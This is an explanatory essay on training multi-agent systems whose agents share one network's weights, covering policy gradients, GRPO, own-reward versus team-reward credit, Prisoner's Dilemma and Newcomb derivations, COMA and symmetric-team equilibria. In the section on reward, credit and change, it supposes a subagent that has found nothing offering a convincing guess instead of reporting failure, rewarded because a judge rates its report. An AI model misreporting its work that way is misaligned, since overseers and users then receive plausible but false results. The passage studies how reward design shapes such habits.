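# One set of weights running many agents: what self-play, debate and subagent training optimize

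## How one network comes to play many agents

Some artificial intelligence systems have several agents that cooperate or compete, and in many of these systems every agent is a copy of the same neural network. The copies may be teammates, opponents in a game, the two sides of a debate, or a manager and its assistants. Developers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. When many copies run at once, the training program collects what they all did and uses it to make a single update to their shared network. Researchers call this parameter sharing.

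In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for research tasks whose answer is a table of facts about many things. Every agent is a copy of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. One copy, the lead, splits up the question and gives the pieces to as many as ten other copies, which search for the facts in parallel and report back. The lead can repeat this over several turns before it writes the table. A scoring program compares the table with a reference answer and gives the whole attempt a single score. The training algorithm uses this score, and the scores of other attempts at the same question, to update one set of weights. The lead and its assistants all use the updated weights for the next round of questions.

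It is not obvious what this procedure trains, because the lead writes the answer using facts from the assistants, and they all share one score. A wrong table may result from a bad division of the work or from one assistant's failed search, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared reward cannot separate the two. They also tested the roles separately, using the trained network as the lead and the original as the assistants, then the reverse. Each replacement produced a similar gain in item F1, which measures how completely and accurately the system fills in the table's entries. Replacing both raised it most, from 31.2% to 40.0%. The update therefore improved both jobs, although the reward measured only the table.

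### Weights, instances and roles

The weights are the learned numbers that define a neural network. An instance is one running copy of the weights with its own context, which is the prompt, observations and history it takes as input. A role is the part an instance plays, such as lead or assistant; in the literature on language models, the usual terms are orchestrator and subagent. The team is all the instances that take part in one episode, which runs from the question to the score. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the weights fully determine the policy.

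Agents that share one policy can behave differently because the policy's output depends on each agent's situation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) make this point about teams whose members all follow the same strategy, in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. In WideSeek-R1, the lead and the subagents run on the same weights but behave quite differently, because the lead's context opens with one set of instructions and each subagent's with another.

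A shared network has difficulty when two agents' contexts look alike but call for different actions. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports this problem in the video game Pong, where most of the shared networks struggled to learn because their input didn't show which paddle they controlled at that moment. The one exception was an algorithm with memory, which could work out which paddle it was moving from earlier observations. Adding a label for the player to the input solves the problem directly. In Space Invaders, where both players have the same task, the label made no noticeable difference.

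Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single policy can in principle play every agent if everything an agent observes is labelled with that agent's number. No two agents can then have the same observation, so the policy can read the label and do what that agent's own best policy would have done. Any collection of separate policies therefore has an equivalent single policy. Terry and colleagues present this as a guarantee of convergence to optimal policies, which seems to me too strong. The proof shows that the single policy exists, but not that a network of a given size can represent it or that training will find it.

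### How a reward becomes an update

Most of the systems in question learn by a policy gradient, a training method that makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward credited to them. If θ stands for the weights, π for the policy and J for the expected reward, the method moves θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

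Here $a_t$ is the action at step *t*, $s_t$ is the context, and $G_t$ is the reward that followed. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction to push the weights to make that action more likely in that context. The bracket after it, called the advantage, sets the size and sign of the push. It is the reward minus a baseline $b$, which is roughly the expected reward. Actions that did better than the baseline become more likely, and those that did worse become less likely. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the procedure to supervised learning in which the network's own actions serve as the correct answers, weighted by how well they turned out.

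The formula can be applied by running the policy and recording the rewards, without a model of how the environment responds. Each copy's environment can therefore include other running copies, though unlike a game board, they change whenever the weights do.

Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, long a standard choice for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of outputs for the same question, scores each, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

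$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token of output *i* then gets the same advantage $A_i$. Because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, it often needs more samples per question than competing algorithms, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

A toy case shows one update in full. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and makes a single choice: search for a fact, or answer from memory. The probability of searching is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so at θ = 0 it is 50%. Four samples come back. Two searched, and one of these was right; two answered from memory, and both were wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages are therefore 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. At θ = 0 the gradient of the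 log-probability is +0.5 for a search and −0.5 for an answer from memory. Multiplying and averaging gives

$$\frac{0.87 - 0.29 + 0.29 + 0.29}{4} \approx 0.29$$

With a step size of 1, θ moves from 0 to 0.29, and the probability of searching rises from 50% to about 57%. If all four samples had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that such a question contributes nothing to learning, except through GRPO's penalty for moving the policy away from a reference version.

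Each of the four samples can also be a whole team episode, with a lead and ten subagents. Xu and colleagues give every token of every instance in an episode the same advantage. In the successful episode, all eleven instances get 1.73, including any subagent that returned nothing useful. In a failed episode, they all get −0.58, including any subagent that did its job perfectly.

### From hunters on a grid to language models

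The idea of sharing one policy among agents is older than deep learning. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Two hunters that shared a decision policy learned much faster than two that learned separately, because both hunters' moves updated it, but the two pairs eventually performed equally well. Tan imagined one hunter holding the policy while the other sent it observations, received an action, and then reported the reward.

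In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues applied weight sharing to deep networks in tasks where the agents had to invent a code. One task came from a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time and can leave a light switch on or off. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been there. With four prisoners, separate networks that learned their signals by trial and error did no better than networks that could not communicate. A signal helps only if the receiver interprets it as the sender intended, and separate learners have to arrive at the same code independently. The shared network received each agent's number as an input, so the agents could still specialize. Foerster and colleagues trained it with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, rather than a policy gradient.

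Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) followed with a policy-gradient version in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm runs the current policy in every agent, puts all the trajectories into one batch, computes an advantage for each agent's steps, and makes one update. Their largest test had 200 pursuers on a 128-by-128 grid, where at least 16 had to converge on the same cell to make a capture. Policies trained with a few agents often failed with more, even though the agents shared weights.

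Language-model systems took up the method in 2025 and 2026. Nearly all the work selected for Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), falls within eighteen months. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, reported up to 100 subagents for Kimi K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), any copy of the model can launch further copies of itself, and delegation went up to ten levels deep in tests. Sharing weights is common in this literature but not universal. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists systems with one model for all agents, systems with a separate model for each agent, and systems such as Kimi K2.5 with frozen subagents, which run during training but are not updated.

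The simplest reason to share one network is to save memory. If a lead and ten subagents each had their own network of four billion parameters, they would need 44 billion in total. Saving memory this way matters somewhat less now, because developers can keep the large network fixed and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each role. Zeng and colleagues did this to compare the two approaches.

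The case for pooled data is more contested. An episode with eleven instances yields eleven records of experience, and when the instances share weights, every record trains the same network. Gandhi and colleagues add that delegated subtasks are often easier than the original task, so the network gets practice on tasks of varying difficulty as a by-product. But a shared network has to learn every role at once. Across 36 combinations of workflow, task, model size and sharing strategy, Zeng and colleagues found that separate adapters learned faster and usually reached higher peak performance. In one workflow, three instances answered a mathematics problem and a fourth combined their answers; with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at 50.9% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one. When they changed how the shared update weighted the roles, the shared policy matched the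 separate ones in speed and peak performance, which suggests that the weighting had caused more of the gap than sharing itself. Xu and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues had already built related corrections into their training, so that subagents do not dominate the update merely because there are many of them.

In competitive games, sharing weights also supplies an opponent. Terry and colleagues note that having one labelled policy play both sides is the same as naive self-play, where a program learns by playing against itself. Each update changes both the player and the opponent, so they stay matched in skill and nobody has to build a series of opponents by hand.

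### Reward, credit and change

The phrase "what training optimizes" can refer to what receives the reward, what receives the credit for it, or what changes as a result. The reward goes to whatever the grader scores, which may be a finished table, the result of a game or a single subagent's report. The credit goes to the actions that the algorithm makes more or less likely because of that score. Only the weights change. The instances and the team they form end with the episode, and the update carries nothing over from them except through the weights.

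Designers choose the other two, and their choices differ. Xu and colleagues base the reward on the table and credit every instance. Gandhi and colleagues score each copy on its own subtask where they can, and credit its actions with that score. Zhang lists eight kinds of unit that can receive a reward or credit signal, from a single token to the whole team. The unit that gets the credit need not match what the designers want in the end. Gupta and colleagues wanted high joint reward and judged their systems by it, but found that training went consistently better with local rewards, which went only to the agents involved in a particular success or failure.

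These choices matter because people predict a system's goals partly from what it had to do to succeed in training. A subagent that has searched and found nothing can report the failure or offer a plausible guess. If its reward depends on the accuracy of the team's table, training tends to discourage guessing when the guess is wrong, but if its reward depends on a judge's opinion of its own report, a convincing guess may be rewarded even when it makes the table wrong. The two schemes would favour different habits even with the same starting weights and update rule. Past rewards do not settle what a system will pursue in new circumstances, but a prediction that confuses the team's success with the subagent's own starts from the wrong evidence.

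## How rewards from many instances become one update

When several instances run on the same weights, each one's actions push the weights in some direction, and the training program adds these pushes together. Suppose that *n* instances take one action each. Instance *i* takes action $a_i$ in context $s_i$, and the designers choose what credit $C_i$ to give that action. The shared update is then

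$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, C_i\right]$$

For a language model, the update sums gradient contributions from every token that every instance generates. The contributions add because the joint probability of the instances' outputs is the product of each output's probability given its context, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. This still holds when one instance reads another's output before acting, since that output is part of its context.

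Let $R_i$ be the reward of instance *i* and $R$ the total for the team. An own-reward update sets $C_i = R_i$, so each action gets credit only for what its own instance received. A team-reward update sets $C_i = R$ for every instance. Only the team-reward update is, in general, the gradient of the team's expected reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) proves this for agents with a common reward. The proof multiplies the agents' probabilities together, which turns the sum into the ordinary policy gradient of one agent that chooses all the agents' actions.

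Writing the total as a sum of individual rewards shows what the own-reward update leaves out:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, R_i\right]}_{\text{own-reward update}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, R_j\right]}_{\text{cross terms}}$$

Each cross term credits one instance's action with another instance's reward. A team of eleven has 11 own terms and 110 cross terms. (This split, and the calculations on the Prisoner's Dilemma that follow, are original derivations, although they use only standard formulas.)

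Many systems have only a team reward, so they offer no choice between updating each agent on its own reward and on the team's. WideSeek-R1 scores one table, and its designers would have to invent a separate score for each subagent before they could use individual rewards. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for training language models as a team partly because individual rewards that encourage collaboration take complex design work for every agent.

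### Why a baseline changes nothing on average

The cross terms matter only if the instances affect one another. To see why, take any number $b$ that does not depend on the action, and use it as the credit:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions must sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others. If every action receives the same credit, the resulting changes to the weights average to zero. Subtracting the same baseline from every action's credit therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

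The same argument applies to a teammate's reward that the action could not have influenced. If eleven copies work on eleven unrelated problems, all 110 cross terms are zero in expectation, so the own-reward and team-reward updates point the same way on average. The team-reward update is much noisier, because it also credits or blames each action for ten results that the action didn't affect.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an agent's baseline may not depend on that agent's own action. It may depend on the other agents' actions, and some credit assignment schemes use baselines that do.

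GRPO's group average slightly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output being scored, because the average includes that output's reward. With 64 independent samples, subtracting the average makes the expected update one sixty-fourth smaller but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives some questions more weight than others.

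### Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

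Let two instances of one policy play this game, each cooperating independently with probability *p*. To separate the two ways in which *p* affects an instance, write *q* for the other instance's probability for a moment. The first instance's expected payoff is

$$u(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 4q - pq$$

This changes with the instance's own probability at the rate −(1 + *q*) and with the other's at the rate 4 − *p*. Both instances run on the same weights, so *q* always equals *p*, and the rates are −(1 + *p*) and 4 − *p*. At *p* = 0.5 they are −1.5 and +3.5. The own-reward update uses only the first rate, and the team-reward update uses the sum of the two, which is +2 at this value of *p*.

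The individual samples give the same result. This example uses the single-weight policy from the earlier toy case, starting at θ = 0, with cooperating in place of searching. The gradient of the log-probability is again +0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. The table shows these gradients multiplied by the credit and summed over the two instances.

| What the instances did | Payoffs | Push on θ, own-reward | Push on θ, team-reward |
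|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 and 3 | +3 | +6 |
| First cooperated, second defected | 0 and 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| First defected, second cooperated | 5 and 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Both defected | 1 and 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 2.25 each | −0.75 | +1 |

When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the own-reward update gives the defector's action a credit of 5 and the cooperator's a credit of 0, which pushes the shared weight toward defection. The team-reward update gives both actions a credit of 5, so their effects on the weight cancel. The team-reward update then depends only on how mutual cooperation, worth 6 to the team, compares with mutual defection, worth 2.

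One own-reward step with a step size of 1 moves θ to −0.75 and lowers *p* to about 0.32. If only one instance had changed, its expected payoff against a partner with the old weights would have risen from 2.25 to 2.52. But both instances run on the new weights, so each one's expected payoff falls to 1.86. Since −(1 + *p*) is negative for every *p*, further steps keep lowering *p* until both instances nearly always defect and get 1 each. In the same game and from the same starting weights, one team-reward step raises *p* to about 0.73 and the expected payoff to 2.66, and training continues toward mutual cooperation and 3 each.

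Sharing weights doesn't by itself make copies cooperate, because the own-reward update is the sum of the updates two separate learners would make if each followed its own gradient from the same starting point. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) uses essentially this update for separate learners, each trying to increase its own return.

In repeated games, players can punish defection in later rounds, so cooperation can last even when each player maximizes only its own reward. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) tested whether policy-gradient self-play finds strategies that sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The policies had a memory of the previous round, which is enough for tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) and other such strategies. Self-play failed to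 find them, even with payoffs well within the range where human players do. Self-play can therefore lead to defection even when cooperation would be a stable outcome.

### Changing what training varies

Training each instance on its own reward leads to defection here because the two instances are assumed to choose independently at random. When one instance happens to defect, the other is no more likely to defect, so the update compares cooperating and defecting against the same mix of partners.

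Now suppose that both copies always take the same sampled action, perhaps because they receive identical prompts and use the same random numbers. The mixed outcomes disappear. Cooperation always brings an instance 3 and defection always brings it 1, so its own reward favours cooperation. Each instance expects 1 + 2*p*, which rises with *p*. The correlation need not be perfect. If the copies share a random draw in a fraction *c* of games and choose independently in the rest, an instance's own reward pushes *p* at the rate

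$$2c - (1-c)(1+p)$$

At *p* = 0.5 this is positive when *c* exceeds about 0.43. If the copies share more than half their draws, training moves toward full cooperation from any starting point.

Training can also vary the weights instead of the actions. Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, work in this way. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with up to eight billion parameters. Their program makes *N* versions of the model by adding random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the weights, scores each version, and moves the weights toward the noise that did well:

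$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

Here α is the step size and $R_n$ is the normalized score. Each version always gave its most probable answer, so differences in score came entirely from the weights. With only thirty versions per step, the method brought a three-billion-parameter model to 60.5% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, against 32.5% for the better of two GRPO runs. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the objective as the expected reward over random perturbations of the weights.

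These experiments scored one model at a time on problems with a right answer. In a game between copies, the result would depend on which policies play each other. For example, suppose two perturbed versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma policy have *p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.6. If each plays against a copy of itself, the first earns 2.04 per instance and the second 2.44, so training moves toward cooperation, even though each score is only one instance's reward. If each plays against the unperturbed policy at *p* = 0.5, the first earns 2.40 and the second 2.10, so training moves toward defection.

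Training improves whatever it varies and compares, and holds the rest fixed. A policy gradient on one instance's own reward varies that instance's action and holds the other instance's behaviour fixed. Perturbing the weights of both copies together varies the behaviour of the pair. The result also depends on the reward. A policy gradient on the team's reward still varies one action at a time, but it leads to cooperation because the reward includes the action's effect on every instance.

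*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows why changes to one action at a time are enough in the team case. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues study a decision-maker that cannot tell some of its situations apart, and they note that a team with limited communication can be treated as a single player of this kind. The rate at which total expected utility changes with the probability of an action is a sum over every point where the player might face the choice. Each term is the expected utility of taking the action at that point only and following the usual policy everywhere else. The rate for a joint change is therefore the sum of the rates for single changes, provided each is measured in total utility.

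### The same split in Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have discussed a similar conflict since the 1960s. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds a small prize. A predictor puts a larger prize in the opaque box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. Once the boxes are filled, taking both always gives more, but players whose policy is to take only the opaque box find the larger prize in it.

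*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in problems like this, where rewards depend on the policy as well as on the action. In its version, the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p*, the policy's probability of taking only that box, and the transparent box holds 5. Taking one box brings 10*p* on average, and taking both brings 10*p* + 5. For any fixed policy, switching from two boxes to one lowers the average reward by 5. But the policy's overall average is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when it always takes one box. The slope of +5 is the sum of −5 through the action and +10 through the prediction. These terms correspond to the −(1 + *p*) and 4 − *p* of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the predictor in place of the other copy.

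Bell and colleagues prove that learners that estimate a value for each action, as Q-learning does, can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one whose every action is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. When both players in a symmetric game follow the same policy, it is ratifiable exactly when the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, which in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. They contrast this with earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies, which usually settle on the policy with the highest expected reward. They left policy-gradient methods for later research, but in their version of Newcomb's problem, the standard policy-gradient formula includes the −5 and omits the +10, so it leads to taking both boxes.

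The essay *Partial Agency* gives a rough intuition for the omission. A player's strategy affects its payoff directly, through the player's own actions, and indirectly, because other players know the strategy and respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player optimizes only the direct effect, as if the gradient through the other players' responses were blocked. The essay suggests that learning processes tend to produce such partial optimization by default. The split between own and cross terms makes this claim exact for copies that share weights, but it also shows that the default depends on the reward, because crediting both copies with the team's total restores the indirect effect.

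*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) proposes another remedy, which is to credit each action with the rewards of the whole episode, including earlier ones. It argues that a policy gradient would then learn a form of "updateless" behaviour, meaning roughly that the agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. I doubt this works with ordinary sampling. A reward that arrived before the action was drawn cannot depend on the draw, so it acts as a baseline and adds only noise. The earlier reward would make a difference if something correlated it with the draw, such as a predictor that knew the random numbers.

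The same distinction appears in performative reinforcement learning, which studies policies that change their own environment, such as a recommender system that alters its users' tastes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy stable if it is the best response to the environment it creates, and optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded. It gives an example where the optimal policy earns more than the stable one. Chen and Huang's *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier methods aimed only for stability, because they held the environment fixed each time they retrained the policy. Its own algorithm compares slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and provably reaches the optimal policy under conditions that include a limit on how strongly the environment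 reacts. If the other copy counts as the environment, mutual defection is the stable policy and mutual cooperation is the optimal one.

Mean field theory models very large crowds of similar agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière, 2021) presents a single algorithm that can learn either a Nash equilibrium or the best outcome for the whole crowd. It keeps one estimate of how good each action is and another of how the crowd behaves. If the crowd estimate changes much more slowly than the action estimate, each agent in effect optimizes against a fixed crowd, and the algorithm converges to the Nash equilibrium. If it changes much faster, the crowd moves with the policy, and the algorithm converges to the best outcome for the whole crowd. *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*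 (An, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to learning rates between these extremes.

### An experiment with whole learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested what happens when a second process compares whole learners. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. The basic algorithm, a policy gradient that credited each action only with the current round's reward, learned to defect, as expected.

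The experimenters then trained many such learners at once and added population-based training, which periodically replaces weaker learners with copies of stronger ones. The reward and each learner's internal rule stayed the same, but cooperation often appeared in large populations. A cooperative learner tends to play against its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well when population-based training compares it with others.

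Two further tests support this explanation. The first interfered with the comparison between learners by rotating them through different copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to near its original level, although it still reached as much as 20% with small populations and frequent comparisons. The second test replaced the population with a Q-learning agent, again with credit for the current round only. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate when it had just cooperated. In three of five runs, this correlation alone kept it cooperating 80–90% of the time.

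These problems were deliberately tiny, with a single adjustable number in the policy-gradient case. They show that an outer comparison can reverse what a learner does, but not how often this happens in large systems. But developers of large models also compare whole training runs and keep the better ones, so they may select for effects that the update inside each run ignores.

### Sharper credit for the same team reward

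The team-reward update points in the right direction for the team, but each action's credit includes everything its teammates did. Difference rewards remove much of this noise. They compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken some default action *c* instead:

$$D_i = R(a) - R(a_{-i}, c)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the default action is to defect. An instance that cooperates with a cooperator raises the total reward from 5 to 6 and gets a credit of 1. If it cooperates with a defector, it raises the total from 2 to 5 and gets 3. An instance that defects gets 0. The credit now favours cooperation whatever the partner does. The subtracted term does not depend on the instance's actual action, so it is a valid baseline, and the expected update is the same as with the team reward.

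The difficulty is finding out what would have happened. Each agent needs its own rerun of the situation, which requires a simulator, and somebody has to choose a sensible default. Foerster and colleagues designed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, to avoid both problems. COMA trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the team's future reward *Q* from the overall state and everybody's actions. It then replaces the default with an average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the policy's own probabilities:

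$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s_i)\, Q\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, a')\bigr)$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma at *p* = 0.5, a perfect critic would give a push of +0.5 when both instances cooperate, +1 when one does, and +1.5 when neither does. The average is +1, the same as in the plain team-reward update, but the plain pushes ranged from −2 to +6, while the critic's all point toward cooperation. Even a game in which both defected now pushes toward cooperation, because the critic can estimate that either instance would have helped the team by cooperating. COMA therefore makes the team-reward update less noisy without moving any credit back toward the instance's own reward.

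Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where one shared policy controlled each unit based on what that unit could see. Every unit received the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and victories. With five flying units called wraiths, COMA won 82% of battles. A version with an ordinary baseline won 76%, and two versions whose critics used only one unit's information won 57% and 18%. COMA also had the highest average on the other three maps, but its confidence intervals on those maps overlapped with those of the ordinary baseline. All the methods used the same team reward, so the large gaps came from how well each estimated an action's contribution.

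COMA's average is easy to compute when an agent has few possible actions. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, there are infinitely many alternatives, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) revisits what the default action should be.

### Mixtures and comparisons within a team

Some designers do combine the two kinds of reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which replicas of one network controlled the five heroes of a team in a video game. A setting called team spirit mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average, and the eventual aim was to use the average alone. If τ is the weight on the average, each hero's credit is

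$$C_i = (1-\tau) R_i + \tau \bar{R}$$

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this credit makes the policy settle at *p* = 2.5τ − 1 when that value is between 0 and 1. The instances learn to defect if τ is below 0.4 and to cooperate if it is above 0.8. At 0.6, they cooperate half the time. A mixed reward can therefore produce a policy that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, which neither reward would produce alone.

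A seemingly small change can have the opposite effect. GRPO compares separate attempts at the same question. Suppose a designer instead subtracted the two instances' average payoff in a game from each instance's payoff. That average is not a valid baseline, because it depends on each instance's action through the partner's payoff. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would give both instances an advantage of zero, while in a mixed game the defector would get +2.5 and the cooperator −2.5. The average push on θ would be −1.25, stronger than the −0.75 from using each instance's own reward, because each instance now gains from its partner's loss. If the instances shared a team reward, the same subtraction would make every advantage zero, and they would learn nothing.

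## Shared reward: when copies are trained as a team

Crediting every copy with the team's reward pushes the shared policy toward higher expected reward for the team. If training converges, it should stop at a policy that no small change would improve. Emmons and colleagues proved that, when the copies are interchangeable, no single copy could then raise the team's reward by changing its own behaviour, however drastically, while the others kept to the shared policy.

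### Two taxis with one policy

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the result with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work, and each taxi must pick a group without observing the other's choice. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. With separate policies, Auto can always drive to work and Mobile can always drive home, so the team always earns 2.

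A shared policy can't do this if both taxis have identical inputs. The policy can randomize, and each taxi makes its own draw, but both must drive to work with the same probability *p*. They then pick different groups with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the expected payoff is

$$U(p) = 1 + 2p(1-p)$$

The team's payoff peaks at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 1.5. Training on it therefore produces a policy that chooses by coin toss, and the team earns a quarter less than it could.

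Neither taxi can improve on the coin toss by changing its policy alone. If Mobile picks at random, Auto has an even chance of picking a different group from Mobile whatever it does, so all its options are worth 1.5. The pair could do better by changing in opposite directions. If *p* is Auto's probability of driving to work and *q* is Mobile's, the payoff is 1 + *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. Moving *p* to 0.6 and *q* to 0.4 raises it to 1.52, while moving both to 0.6 lowers it to 1.48. A shared policy with identical inputs gives both taxis the same probability, so its payoff can't exceed 1.5.

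### Why no copy gains by changing alone

The theorem covers common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff, and it requires that swapping the players who share a strategy leaves the payoffs unchanged. In such a game, any strategy that is locally optimal among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose *n* copies share a locally optimal strategy, but one of them could raise the team's expected payoff by an amount Δ if it switched to some action *a*. Now let every copy switch to *a* with a tiny probability ε and otherwise act as before. The chance that exactly one copy switches is about *n*ε, and the chance that two or more switch is at most about *n*²ε²/2. A lone switch gains Δ on average. Several switches at once may do harm, but the harm has some upper limit *L*. The team's expected payoff therefore changes by at least roughly

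$$n\varepsilon\,\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}n^2\varepsilon^2 L$$

For small enough ε the first term is larger, so a small shared change would have improved the payoff, and the strategy was not locally optimal. With ten copies, the change still improves the payoff even if a clash loses a hundred times what a lone switch gains, as long as each copy switches only once in a thousand times.

Although training explores only nearby policies, the conclusion covers every action a copy could switch to, including ones the policy never takes. It also holds approximately when the players' payoffs differ slightly. Emmons and colleagues show that if each player's payoff is within ε of the common one, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

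If a developer takes a shared policy that has reached such a peak, freezes all but one copy, and keeps training that copy, then by the theorem the training cannot improve the result. The developer has to change at least two copies to do better.

The proof assumes that a copy can make one action slightly more likely without changing anything else. This may not be possible in a neural network, because changing the weights to alter behavior in one context often alters it in others. Emmons and colleagues note a similar problem with continuous actions, where a policy often samples from a bell curve and can't shift a little probability onto a single action. Training can therefore stall at weights that are not a local optimum among strategies, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

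### When copies can change separately

The theorem does not cover copies changing in different ways, which can improve the payoff in the coin-toss example. If Auto drifts to driving to work 60% of the time, Mobile's best reply is to always drive home, which raises the team's payoff to 1.6. Emmons and colleagues proved this more generally. Leaving aside games with certain ties between actions, a shared local optimum remains a local optimum under separate changes exactly when it is deterministic. If any copy randomizes, some combination of small, different changes would improve the payoff.

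They then measured how often this happens in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared strategy they found involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of the games with random payoffs, depending on the size of the game, and in none of the games whose highest payoff requires everyone to choose the same action.

A deterministic optimum can be stable even when the team could do better. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Without a way to decide which robot takes *b*, their best chance of getting exactly one *b* is for each to choose *b* with probability one in ten and *c* otherwise, which works only 39% of the time. The best shared policy is therefore for all ten to choose *a*. This earns almost as much as the arrangement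 with one *b*, and no small change would improve it, even if the robots changed separately.

Copies with separate weights may still fail to find the better arrangement. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if their choices differ, nothing if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. If both start at 0, either agent could earn the team 2 by switching alone, but if both switch in the same update, the team's reward falls to −1.

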